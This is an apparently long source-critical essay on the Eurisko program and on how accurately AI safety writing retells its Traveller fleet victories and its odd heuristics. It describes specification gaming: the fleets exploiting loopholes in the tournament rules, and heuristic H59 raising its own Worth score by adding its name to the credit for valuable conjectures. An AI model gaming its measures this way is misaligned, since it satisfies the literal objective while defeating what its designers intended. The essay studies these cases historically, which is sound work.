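# How reliable are the Eurisko stories told in AI safety writing?

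## What was Eurisko, and which stories are told about it?

Eurisko (Greek for "I discover") was a computer program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It was meant to find new concepts and new heuristics in fields such as number theory and chip design. Heuristics are rules of thumb of the form "if this holds, then try that", and Eurisko stored them as data, so one heuristic could examine and change another. In 1981 and 1982, fleets that Lenat and the program designed won the national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS), a fleet-design wargame from the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Writers on AI safety still cite those wins, together with two odd heuristics from Eurisko's runs, as early cases of a machine doing what its instructions said but not what they were intended to achieve. Lenat kept the source code private, and outsiders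 could read it only after it was found in a public archive in 2023.

### From AM to Eurisko

Lenat studied physics and mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania, took an introductory course in artificial intelligence in 1971, and moved to Stanford the next year. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), one of his first programs there consisted of about a hundred subroutines that each imitated an expert. Together they reproduced another researcher's thesis program perfectly but could do nothing else. Lenat decided that knowing the target in advance had made the job too easy, and that his next program should have no target.

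That program was AM, the Automated Mathematician. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics, then let it run. AM arrived at the natural numbers and arithmetic. A heuristic for studying the inverse of an interesting function led from multiplication to divisors, and another for looking at extreme cases led to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Stanford accepted the work as Lenat's doctoral thesis in 1976.

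In *EURISKO*, his main article on the successor program, published in 1983, Lenat explained why AM had worked and why it had stopped. Each AM concept rested on a short test written in the programming language Lisp. The test for "set of sets", for instance, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" produces a test for lists of lists, which is a sensible new concept. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that blind edits to a few lines of it often yield good mathematics, and Lenat conceded that AM's success, seen this way, looked "much more like a fluke". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits stopped yielding good mathematics.

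In 1976 Lenat had a simpler diagnosis. AM's heuristics dealt with sets, but AM had moved into number theory and had no way to find heuristics for it. So its successor should treat heuristics as another subject to explore, and apply its heuristics to them. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) also gives a practical motive. Builders of expert systems got their rules by questioning human experts, and many young fields had no experts to question. AM gathered examples, looked for patterns, tested conjectures and made new definitions. Eurisko's design added two steps, drawing new heuristics from experience and, more rarely, changing how the program represented its knowledge.

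The early attempts went badly because each heuristic had only one IF part and one THEN part. Many of these parts were over a page of Lisp, and arbitrary edits to a page of code nearly always break it. Over six years Lenat split these parts into many small labelled pieces. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce usable heuristics again.

### Units, slots, Worth and MyCreator

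Eurisko stores each concept as a unit, a record whose named fields are called slots. A heuristic is a unit as well, and so is each kind of slot. To prepare the program for TCS, Lenat added 146 units by hand. One of them describes the energy gun, a weapon that a ship in the game can carry. These are some of its slots as the 1983 article prints them:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | classes to which energy guns belong |
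| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | pointer to a second unit, with the odds of hitting |
| InitialWorth, Worth | 500, 100 | value of energy guns to a ship, at first and later |
| MyInitialWorth, MyWorth | 500, 400 | value of this unit to Eurisko, at first and later |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | maker of the unit |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19 | a month before the first tournament |

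Worth runs from 0 to 1000. The energy gun started at 500, but dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to make these guns harmless. Almost every simulated ship then carried the armour, ships armed with energy guns kept losing, and the Worth of EnergyGun fell to 100. Eurisko also concluded from those defeats that a weapon unable to hit at one of the game's ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this a good rule, but the guns had failed mainly because of the armour, not their range.

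The prefix "My" marks a fact about the record inside the program, not about the thing it describes. MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little of use. MyCreator names the person who typed in the record or the heuristic that produced it, whereas a slot called Creator would name the inventor of the energy gun. According to Johnson, every MyCreator slot held Lenat's name at the start, and more and more of them held the names of heuristics as the program ran.

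The record of origins let a heuristic look for patterns in everything that one person or one heuristic had contributed. Worth affected what the program did next, because one of the rules for ordering heuristics put those with higher Worth first, other things being equal. A heuristic with an undeservedly high Worth could therefore get more than its share of the machine's time.

### How the program ran

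Eurisko worked in three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it and reviewed the result. The outer loop picked a topic, such as Games or NumberTheory, and stayed with it for anything from minutes to (rarely) days of computer time. Every topic had an agenda, a list of tasks with ratings and reasons attached. The middle loop picked a task from the agenda, such as "find some examples of prime palindromes". The inner loop picked individual heuristics and ran them.

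To choose a task, the program took the one with the highest rating and recalculated that rating from the reasons for the task. The rating usually stayed the same or fell, because reasons could become outdated. If it fell below the next task's rating, the program returned the task to the agenda and recalculated the next task's rating in the same way. Once it had chosen a task, the program collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept, or to any more general concept, and set limits on time and memory. It checked the conditions in the heuristics' If slots and carried out the actions in their Then slots until it reached a limit or ran out of heuristics. It then reviewed the task, recording how many heuristics had succeeded and what resources they had used. If the task had failed, the program usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

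Lenat describes one run in which Eurisko generalised one of its own heuristics, H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and a second heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. A third then replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, giving each only some chance of being followed while it tracked their results. One that survived was a rule never to replace AND with OR in the If slot of a heuristic.

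Eurisko was less independent than this may suggest. Lenat had also stored its control loops as units, hoping that Eurisko would improve them, but its changes to them "always resulted in bugs". During the work on TCS, he reviewed the output after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked, so a heuristic's standing could reflect his opinion as well as its past performance.

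Eurisko found new heuristics slowly. In about 500 hours of running on mathematics, it produced another thousand concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Those 200 included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought the program had done best in TCS and three-dimensional microchip design, two fields that people had hardly explored.

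### The three stories

AI safety writing has held on to three episodes from all this.

- Eurisko's fleets won the TCS tournaments of 1981 and 1982 against human players. They did so by exploiting loopholes that the authors of the rules had not foreseen.
- One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, rose almost to the highest possible Worth. Lenat found that it got there by adding its own name to the discoverers of valuable conjectures.
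- Another heuristic called for the removal of all machine-made heuristics. Eurisko removed that very heuristic among the first, and the problem went away.

The fleets take up about ten pages of the 1983 article. Lenat gives the self-crediting heuristic (H59) and the self-deleting heuristic a short paragraph each, on the same page, and introduces them as strange "bugs".

AI safety researchers now call such episodes "specification gaming", a term much newer than the episodes themselves. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised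 the bottom face without stacking anything. Victoria Krakovna has kept a public list of such cases since 2018, and it held around 60 when the article was published.

H59 fits the definition well, because Worth was supposed to measure how useful a heuristic was, and H59 gained Worth without being useful. Whether the fleets fit depends on whose intention counts. Krakovna and colleagues grant that a loophole is harmless when the only question is whether a program can reach its stated goal, and Lenat's stated goal was to win the tournament. But the game's designers did not get what they intended. The self-deleting heuristic barely fits, because in Lenat's account it doesn't score well on anything.

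### The early accounts

All three stories come from a few texts written in the first half of the 1980s by Lenat, people connected with the tournament, and one journalist who interviewed Lenat. Other people witnessed at least the games the fleets played, but Lenat is the only source for the stories about the two heuristics.

- March 1981: Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, drafted a description of the system. Russell Greiner had built the language underlying Eurisko with Lenat and Greg Harris, so he knew the machinery at first hand. His file predates the first tournament by three months and can say nothing about the fleets' success.
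- 1981: issue 10 of the *Traveller* magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, listed the winning fleet. A player posting as collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, has transcribed the listing, which has 96 ships, 75 of them of a "Eurisko class". The tournament's organisers could vouch for the ships and the results, though hardly for how much of the design came from a program. The 1982 fleet is more obscure: Pete, another enthusiast, who took up the subject some 35 years later, had the 1981 listing and was still asking whether one existed for the second year.
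- February 1982: Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, proposed changes to the rules after the first season. Doug Housman ran tournament play and knew which kinds of fleet had been winning. He mentions neither Lenat nor Eurisko, which makes him useful as a check. His draft survives among Lenat's own files in SAILDART, the public archive of backup tapes from the Stanford AI Laboratory.
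- 1982 and 1983: Lenat published three long articles under the heading "The Nature of Heuristics" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat (1982) opened the series, when he was an assistant professor at Stanford and a consultant to the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. The journal received the third, the one with all three stories in it, in August 1982, within weeks of the second tournament. Lenat had run the program, entered the fleets and inspected the heuristics himself. Nobody was better placed to know, and nobody had more to gain from a good result.
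- 1984: Lenat and John Seely Brown wrote an article on why AM and Eurisko appeared to work. On Eurisko's runs this is Lenat's first-hand testimony again, with more hindsight and after critics had begun to question AM.
- August 1984: Johnson, a freelance journalist writing about attempts to build intelligent machines, interviewed Lenat three years after the first win and also quoted from the 1983 article. Nothing he wrote suggests that he attended a tournament or watched Eurisko make a discovery. What he knew at first hand was what Lenat told him, so where he supplies a detail that the 1983 article lacks, such as the slot into which H59 wrote its name, the likeliest source is Lenat.

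## What do the earliest accounts say about the Traveller tournaments?

Trillion Credit Squadron gives each player an imaginary trillion credits and over a hundred pages of rules for spending them on warships. Players choose each ship's size, weapons, armour and fuel load, then group the ships into a fleet to fight other fleets. Game Designers' Workshop (GDW), the Illinois company behind *Traveller*, ran a tournament for the game at Origins, a convention held over the Fourth of July weekend. Lenat entered in San Mateo, California, in 1981 and in Baltimore in 1982, and reports winning both six-round knockout tournaments. He adds that nobody involved with Eurisko had played or watched the game before the first tournament, and that there were no practice rounds.

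The fullest account is in Lenat's 1983 article. He had already announced the first win in *Learning program helps win national fleet wargame tournament*, a note on pages 16 and 17 of the January 1982 issue of an artificial intelligence newsletter, according to the online bibliography dblp (*SIGART Newsletter, Volume 79*, 1982). This is probably the report whose abstract begins "During the month of June 1981", since the author, subject and date fit, but the dblp page has no abstract to confirm this. Either way, Lenat wrote the note himself, so it can't serve as an independent check on his article.

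### Designing the first fleet

The 146 units that Lenat typed in covered weapons, screens and kinds of damage. They also covered playing a game and running a simulation, two activities that were new to Eurisko. He added three heuristics to manage the simulations. They checked whether a battle was over, tried to predict its winner and detected battles that would never end. For example, if one side was ahead and its lead kept growing, Eurisko could declare it the winner early. If the balance hardly changed for several rounds, Eurisko could declare a draw.

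The battles began as an ordinary task on Eurisko's agenda. The unit for playing out a *Traveller* battle had no examples, so a general heuristic added the task of finding some. For each example, Eurisko had to design fleets and simulate a battle. It then compared the two fleets, which often differed only in a few ships, generated many rules that would each have favoured the winner, and tested them on the records of earlier battles. If several rules survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When that happened, Eurisko kept all the candidates at a somewhat lower Worth and tried a very different fleet.

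Lenat started the program with what looked like a good fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one spinal mount, a huge gun that could destroy another ship with a single shot. He writes that GDW's designers had built a mathematical model of the game, which had convinced them that about twenty such ships made the best possible fleet. Nobody could check this by trying every possible fleet, because with 50 parameters per ship and about ten values for each, a single ship has something like 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships.

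At first Eurisko changed the designs at random. Then it found that fleets did better with more ships, and with smaller and more heavily armoured ones. The program concluded from this that the right choice in the game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Its final ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum. They carried one of each type of small weapon, where a human designer might have chosen none or many. The fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Masses of small missiles had mostly replaced big guns, and 75 of the ships were slow, heavily armoured missile carriers.

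Two stranger ships came from an accident. In one simulated battle, a poor fleet lost everything except a tiny, unarmoured and very agile lifeboat, which the enemy's larger ships could not hit however many rounds they fired. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship, and another rule led it to look for something that could destroy one. It eventually found a ship with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible guidance computer and a single enormous accelerator. Players usually ignored the accelerator because its broad beam glances off heavy armour, but it is very easy to aim, and a lifeboat has no armour. Almost any normal warship would have destroyed this ship quickly, so it was useful only against an opponent who had also thought of lifeboats. No opponent had, and Lenat was "a little disappointed".

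The article's clearest example of a loophole is in the rule for crew losses. A hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship, but a second would have left only ten.

### The published fleet

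GDW's magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, listed the ships Lenat entered, so this description can be compared with them. *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion between Munn, Clark and others on a mailing list for *Traveller* players, includes two versions of the listing. Mark Clark summarised the original, which he had found on pages 38 and 39 of issue 10. Django Upton then posted a full listing from a file he had obtained from a fan group. Apart from rounding, the two versions agree on the number and size of the ships in every class, so Upton's copy is probably accurate on those points at least.

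| Class | Ships | Tons each | Agility | Armour code | Main weapon | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | J | missiles | 131 |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | B | missiles | 170 |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | E | meson gun | unknown |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | B | particle accelerator | 263 |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | J | missiles | 19 |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | A | missiles | 2 |

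The armour codes are letters, and a later letter means more armour. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post about the tournament, has a key to most of the rest of the code, except for I and O.

Much of this fits the article. The fleet has 96 ships, and the 75 in the main battle line have an agility of 2. Each of those 75 carries a single battery of lasers, which Lenat says was there only to absorb damage. Hans Rancke-Madsen, another player in the discussion by Munn and colleagues, guessed the same purpose from the designs. The defender could choose which weapon in a category a hit destroyed, so a useless weapon could protect a useful one.

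Whoever or whatever chose the ships' sizes also seems to have known the exact tonnage at which the rules changed. According to a player in the discussion that collins355 started, ships of 20,000 tons or more were easier to hit. The two largest classes weigh 19,980 and 19,600 tons. The 75 main ships are "buffered planetoids", asteroids hollowed out to make a cheap hull. Lenat doesn't mention this saving in his account of the tournament.

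He also leaves out about 18 of the fleet's 96 ships. He describes only the 75 missile ships, one lifeboat and "a couple" of lifeboat killers. The listing also has seven Wasps, which players take to be the lifeboats; three Quellers, whose accelerators match the lifeboat killer's; and eleven ships of three other classes.

The same player explains the four Garters as tankers. The 1981 rules, as the discussion quotes them, required ships that could collect fuel from a gas giant to hold at least 10% of the fleet's total fuel capacity. Only the Garters and Quellers have hulls of a suitable shape. According to the listing, these seven ships hold about 10.7% of the total, including external tanks, and neither class would have met the requirement alone. Such a narrow margin is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the fuel figures are accurate and that someone designed the fleet around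 this rule.

The lifeboats and their killers match Lenat's article less closely. He describes the original lifeboat as unarmoured and its successor in the fleet as purely defensive, but the Wasp has the same armour code as the Eurisko class and carries a bay of missiles. He gives the killer no armour and one weapon, whereas the Queller has armour and several small batteries besides its accelerator. He may have been describing the designs as Eurisko first found them, before he or the program improved them. He may also have simplified them for readers who didn't care about the game. Either way, the basic idea holds, but his article is a poor guide to the details of the ships.

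The crew loophole is harder to match to the fleet. No ship in the listing has a crew of 101, although the crew figure for the four Cisors is missing. The main class has a crew of 131, and a hit would reduce it to 100. Lenat does not say which year's fleet used the trick. It may have belonged to the 1982 ships or to a design he never entered, but nothing outside his article supports his account of it.

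Players have raised two doubts about whether the 1981 fleet was legal at all. Its price is one. The figures in the listing add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, so the fleet fits the budget only if the rules gave a discount of at least 18.5%, presumably for building many ships of the same design. [This would be generous but not absurd for an order of 75.]

The other doubt concerns the drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can discard. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a discussion on a *Traveller* forum, one player argues that the fleet relied on these tanks to travel the required distance and that the referees should have disqualified it. Another replies that the tournament allowed the tanks until 1983. Lenat's article supports the reply, since it lists the end of drop tanks among the changes coming in July 1983.

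### Six rounds in San Mateo

Almost all of the other entrants brought about twenty large ships with spinal mounts, little armour and fairly high agility. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle against such a fleet:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Lenat's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | not given |

In the first exchange Lenat lost 15 ships and his opponent lost five, but those were only 16% of Lenat's fleet and a quarter of his opponent's. Each of the opponent's giant ships could sink only about one ship at a time, however powerful its gun, so much of that power was wasted on small targets. With each giant lost, the opponent could sink fewer ships. The rules also restored the winner's whole fleet before the next round, so Lenat's losses didn't carry over.

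The figures are either a little too neat or slightly wrong. Between the second and fourth exchanges, Lenat lost 24 ships to an opponent who had at most 11 left. If each of those 11 large ships sank one ship per exchange, they could sink no more than 22 in two exchanges. Their smaller weapons may have sunk the rest, but Lenat had said the numbers were approximate, and they read more like an illustration than a record of play.

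Lenat also says this was the most common way his tournament battles went. That can't be right if he means a fight to the finish. By his own account, the second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, the next ones gave up during the first or second round of combat, and the finalist surrendered without a fight. Only the first match could have lasted five exchanges. Johnson places the battle in that match, with the same losses after four exchanges. But he counts one opponent who resigned without firing, while Lenat counts two in his article.

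The other finalist's fleet was much like Lenat's, with heavy armour, few large guns and low agility, but it was less extreme and had no lifeboats or ships to kill them. Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, he would leave only the lifeboat in the front line, withdraw everything else behind it and repair the damage, since nothing the opponent had could hit the lifeboat. The battle would then start again, as often as necessary, until Lenat was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and conceded. The lifeboat therefore decided the final only as a threat, and it was Lenat who saw how to use it that way.

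The runner-up matters for judging what Eurisko contributed, because he had evidently also settled on heavy armour and few big guns, against the recommendations from GDW's model, though he did not have the lifeboat. Lenat doesn't say how he arrived at this design. Of two later accounts, *Note to Self* describes his ships as numerous, fairly small and heavily armoured, while a player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* calls them agile, which contradicts the article. Neither account names a source, and both may be retelling what Lenat wrote. Still, this is one of the easier parts of Lenat's account to believe, because he had little reason to invent a rival whose success makes his own program look less remarkable.

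### Lenat's part in the design

Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox computers, then reviewed its heuristics each morning and removed the bad ones. Because of these reviews, he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, but he stressed that neither could have won alone.

The two numbers are an impression. Measuring the effect of Lenat's morning reviews would take a run without them, and he reports none. His description of who did what is more useful. He credits the program with all of the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the importance of most of them. He recognised the rest himself, and sometimes caught mistakes that Eurisko would otherwise have wasted a great deal of time on before correcting them. He had also described the game to the program, supplied its first fleet and chosen the topic it worked on. Readers might give Eurisko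 more than 40% if they value new ideas most, or less if they think choosing among ideas is the hard part.

Johnson's and Lenat's accounts also help estimate how much work the program could have done before the first tournament. Johnson writes that it fought some 10,000 battles of 2 to 30 minutes each over a period of weeks. In his article, Lenat gives the same range of times and a total of 1,300 hours of computing, but no number of battles.

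- At 2 minutes each, 10,000 battles take about 333 hours. At 30 minutes each, they take 5,000.
- If all 1,300 hours went into 10,000 battles, the average battle lasted just under 8 minutes, which is well within the range.
- From 4 June 1981, when Lenat created the unit for energy guns, to 4 July is 30 days. One computer working 12 hours a night could have run for 360 hours in that time.

The total hours and the number of battles agree, but they don't both fit into June 1981 on one machine. Johnson describes a single computer in Lenat's office running every night. It could have run 10,000 battles in a month only if nearly all of them had been as short as possible, with almost no time left for designing fleets or learning. Four computers could have done the 1,300 hours in the same number of nights, and Lenat's phrase "one or more" allows for that.

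A simpler explanation is that the 1,300 hours cover both years. Lenat writes that Eurisko had spent them "by now", in an article he finished after the second tournament. Johnson may then have applied the whole project's total to the first fleet. The month may also have been shorter than it looks. Lenat made the energy gun's unit by editing an existing one for nuclear missiles, and the unit for the gun's chances of hitting followed 14 minutes later, so he was still typing in the game on 4 June. The story could still be true, but 10,000 is best taken as a rough figure, and it is unclear what it covers.

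### Who else could vouch for the first win?

GDW's magazine is the main source other than Lenat. According to Clark, in the discussion by Munn and colleagues, it reported that Lenat had won at Origins and called his fleet the "most unique", but did not mention a computer. Its only hint of a program is a class name that would have meant nothing to most players. Lenat is the only source for the simulations, the discovery of the lifeboat, the course of the matches and the division of credit.

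His claim that the win made Eurisko "the ranking player in the United States" needs some qualification. *Note to Self* names three TCS tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner: Lenat at Origins, Martin Misciagna at Gen Con East in New Jersey and Mike Moline at Gen Con XIV in Wisconsin. The three winners had no play-off. The post gives no source for this, but a collectors' page, Tome of Treasures' *GenCon East (1981)*, supports part of it by listing TCS among the events that GDW ran at that convention.

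Both of the other conventions came after Origins. Gen Con East took place from 23 to 26 July, according to Tome of Treasures' *Miscellaneous Gen Con venues*, and Gen Con (1981) advertised its main convention for 13 to 16 August. So in early July, Lenat may well have been the only winner of a TCS tournament that year. By the time he wrote his article there were apparently two others, and nobody had established which of the three was best. The blog's author thinks Lenat would have beaten the other two because their fleets were conventional. That seems likely given how the conventional fleets did in San Mateo, but it is a guess, because Lenat never played either of them.

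### The second fleet

GDW changed the rules after the first tournament. Lenat says the directors were chagrined at the success of such a bizarre fleet and wanted to remove the oddities that Eurisko had found. Players could no longer repair damaged ships, so the lifeboat, which had been valuable only as cover for repairs, became nearly worthless.

Some of the change would probably have happened anyway. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a player reading the TCS rulebook for the first time reports that it set a maximum "tech level" of 12 for 1981, 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983. The tech level determines how advanced a fleet's equipment can be. Another player explains that power, agility and spinal mounts are much cheaper at level 13.

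This fits what Lenat says about the second fleet. Most of the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. He still used no large guns, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. Many of Eurisko's old designs were now illegal or useless, but its more general heuristics still worked. The preference for near-extremes soon led to a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. In the final, he writes, the presence of these ships made the opponent resign without firing a shot, as the lifeboat had the year before. Experienced players had jeered at both fleets.

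Johnson adds that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told him that a week would not have been long enough to design the first fleet, but that the second fleet was possible because Eurisko could reuse what it had learned. If so, the second win is better evidence of learning than the first, when Eurisko started with no experience of the game. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much Lenat did during that week, which neither account includes. Lenat gave the 60/40 split for the work as a whole.

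The second fleet also has no known listing to compare with the article, and *Note to Self* found none. The win is probably real, since it would have been reckless of Lenat to invent a result at a public event held only weeks before he submitted the article. But readers have only his word for what the ships were like and why the last opponent resigned.

Lenat said in 1984 that after he won again, the organisers asked him not to compete in 1983 and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won. His own article doesn't mention this. When he revised it in October 1982, three months after the second win, he expected to design a third fleet for rules without drop tanks. "We look forward to the new challenge", he wrote. The request may have come later, or he may have chosen not to mention it in a scientific journal. Johnson quotes nobody from GDW about this.

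## How has the story of the fleets changed in retelling?

Most people who know the story of Eurisko's fleets learned it from later texts. Eric Drexler told it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology that *Traveller* players were still quoting a decade later. The first post in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* reproduces a version printed in *Technology Review*. Malcolm Gladwell quoted Lenat at length in a 2009 *New Yorker* article on how underdogs win, and WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) opens with the tournament in San Mateo. Wikipedia's article on Eurisko cites Gladwell for its description of the fleets, and the Krakovna list has an entry on them.

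In all of these retellings, Lenat and his program win with a strange fleet, but much of the rest differs from what Lenat and Johnson wrote in 1983 and 1984.

| Claim | Early account | Retelling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour, 1981 | Most ships had heavy armour | "No defense" (Gladwell), "lightly armored" (Wikipedia), "defenseless" (Krakovna list) | Wrong |
| Movement, 1981 | Most ships were slow, with an agility of 2 | "No mobility" (Gladwell), "stationary" (Wikipedia, Krakovna list), "agile" (*Technology Review*) | The first two exaggerate; "agile" is wrong |
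| Number of ships, 1981 | 96, with a limit of 100 | "Astronomical" (Gladwell), hundreds (WIRED) | Wrong |
| Strategy, 1982 | A new fleet, very fast and without armour | Much the same as in 1981 (Wikipedia) | Wrong |
| Eurisko sank its own ships in 1982 | No mention | Gladwell, Wikipedia | Possible but unconfirmed |
| The organisers threatened to end the tournament | Lenat said so in 1984 | Officials "announced" it (Wikipedia) | The threat is likely; the announcement has no support |
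| Credit for the fleets | 60% Lenat, 40% Eurisko | Eurisko alone (Gladwell, Krakovna list) | A simplification in the list, an error in Gladwell |

### Armour, movement and numbers

Gladwell quotes Lenat as saying that Eurisko chose an enormous number of small ships like P.T. boats, the torpedo boats of the Second World War. The ships had powerful weapons but "absolutely no defense and no mobility", and a single hit would sink one.

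The part about defence is nearly the reverse of the truth. In his 1983 article, Lenat describes how Eurisko gradually traded agility for heavier armour. The listing in GDW's magazine supports him, since no ship in the fleet has a higher armour code than the 75 ships in the main battle line. Lenat also says that other players mocked the 1981 fleet for lacking large guns, and the 1982 fleet for lacking both large guns and armour. If the first fleet had been unarmoured too, they would probably have mocked it for that in 1981.

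The armour also helped the fleet win. A typical opponent had about twenty ships, each with one huge gun, and a great many smaller energy weapons. Heavy plating made the energy weapons harmless, so each opposing ship could probably do serious harm only with its huge gun. That would explain why about twenty of them sank only 15 of Lenat's ships in the first exchange of fire. Without armour, Lenat's 96 ships would have been vulnerable to the smaller weapons too, and their numbers might not have been enough.

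Gladwell's version is at least right that the big guns could destroy a ship with one shot, whatever its armour, and that Lenat won because his fleet could withstand the losses.

"Stationary" is a more understandable error than "defenseless", because the ships were slow. But agility in this game is a rating for dodging in combat, and a ship with none can still have working engines. By the key to the ship codes in *Note to Self*, the wargamer's blog post on the tournament, even the ten ships with an agility of 0 had manoeuvre drives. The post also lists 1-G as one of the conditions for the 1981 fleets. This was presumably a minimum acceleration, so a ship that couldn't move would have broken the rules.

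The same conditions include a limit of 100 pilots. Every ship needed a pilot, so nobody could have brought the hundreds of ships in WIRED's version, let alone an astronomical number. WIRED also describes several hundred gamers in the hall and a tournament bracket on the wall. A six-round knockout has room for at most 64 entrants, so the others must have been watching or there for something else.

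Each of the 75 ships was 11,100 tons, which is small only compared with the giant ships that other players built. One reader of *Note to Self* wrote that he had imagined a swarm of fighters until he saw the listing.

Some changes do little harm. A player in the 1995 discussion by Munn and colleagues remembered reading in a magazine that all the ships were identical, so that losing one reduced the fleet's firepower but took away no special ability. He had the main idea, since 75 of the 96 ships were identical, but his version left out the handful of special ships, one of which decided the final.

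### Did Lenat confuse his two fleets?

Lenat's description of the fleet in Gladwell's article combines the slow speed of the 1981 ships with the missing armour of the 1982 ships. The error is surprising because Lenat knew the fleets better than anyone. The usual explanation is that after 28 years he had merged the two in his memory.

People mix up the 1981 and 1982 fleets. *Note to Self* criticizes casual accounts for not separating them, and *Technology Review* probably made a similar mistake. It says Eurisko won in 1981 with "a fleet of agile little spacecraft", which sounds much more like the 1982 fleet.

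But the explanation doesn't account for the powerful weapons on Gladwell's ships, since neither fleet relied on large guns. Except in size and number, the ships Lenat described to Gladwell match the lifeboat killer in the 1983 article, which had one enormous accelerator, slow engines and no armour. Lenat may have remembered the oddest design in the fleet as the typical one.

The 1982 fleet is also a candidate here, because one of its key ships, which Lenat classed as offensive, had almost no defences. The 1983 description is still the one to trust, because Lenat wrote it within about a year of the first tournament and it agrees with a listing that GDW had already published.

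Wikipedia's article shows how the later version spread without anyone checking it against the earlier one. It describes the 1981 fleet as "a large number of stationary, lightly armored ships with many small weapons" and cites Gladwell. The small weapons can't have come from Lenat's words in Gladwell, which describe powerful weapons, but they do match the accounts of 1983 and 1984. The article also cites the magazine's listing for the number of ships, but the armour column in that listing, once decoded, contradicts the description of the ships as lightly armoured.

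### The entry in the Krakovna list

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the Krakovna list, includes the full entry, titled "Eurisko - fleet". The entry describes Eurisko winning the TCS competition two years in a row with fleets that exploited loopholes in the rules, for example by spending the trillion credits on "a very large number of stationary and defenseless ships". It lists the author and date as "Lenat, 1983", but gives the title and link of Johnson's 1984 article. It credits Haym Hirsh for the example.

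Johnson contradicts this description. He writes that Eurisko had judged defence more important than offence, that its ships were cheap and "invulnerable", and that most of them were slow and clumsy because of their heavy armour. His phrase "sitting ducks", which he uses a little later for the main battle line, might have misled a hasty reader. More likely the description came from Gladwell, directly or through Wikipedia. Gladwell's astronomical number of ships, with no mobility and no defence, matches the description's "very large number", "stationary" and "defenseless" in nearly the same order.

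No single year's fleet fits the entry, either, since the slow ships had armour and the unarmoured ones were fast.

The mismatch with Johnson goes beyond the ships, because his article doesn't mention loopholes. Lenat had written that the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and had added in brackets that these were "the loopholes in the TCS formulation". Johnson quotes the sentence but replaces the bracketed words with an ellipsis. So a reader who follows the link to check whether Eurisko gamed the rules will instead read about a program that designed a better fleet.

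Lenat's article does support the claim about loopholes at some length. He writes that Eurisko found no basic principles of ship design, only anomalies in the rules that their authors had not foreseen. The entry could therefore stay in the list with a different link and a few different words, such as "slow, heavily armoured ships". It gets the details of the exploit wrong, which makes the winning fleet look more absurd than it was. A mass of armoured missile ships was unusual in 1981, but the runner-up had designed a similar fleet.

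### Ships that sank themselves

In Wikipedia's account of the second win, Eurisko discovered that it was allowed to destroy its own ships, which let it keep much the same strategy. The source is again Gladwell, who again quotes Lenat. In Gladwell's article, the 1982 rules made the agility of a whole fleet count in battle. Lenat recalled that if one of his ships was damaged, it would sink itself, which brought the fleet's agility back up.

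This claim seems to have first reached print in 2009, 27 years after the event, as no known earlier version includes it. Lenat's 1983 account of the tournaments doesn't mention it. Neither does Johnson, who talked to him about two years after the second win, or Drexler, in the passage that players quote.

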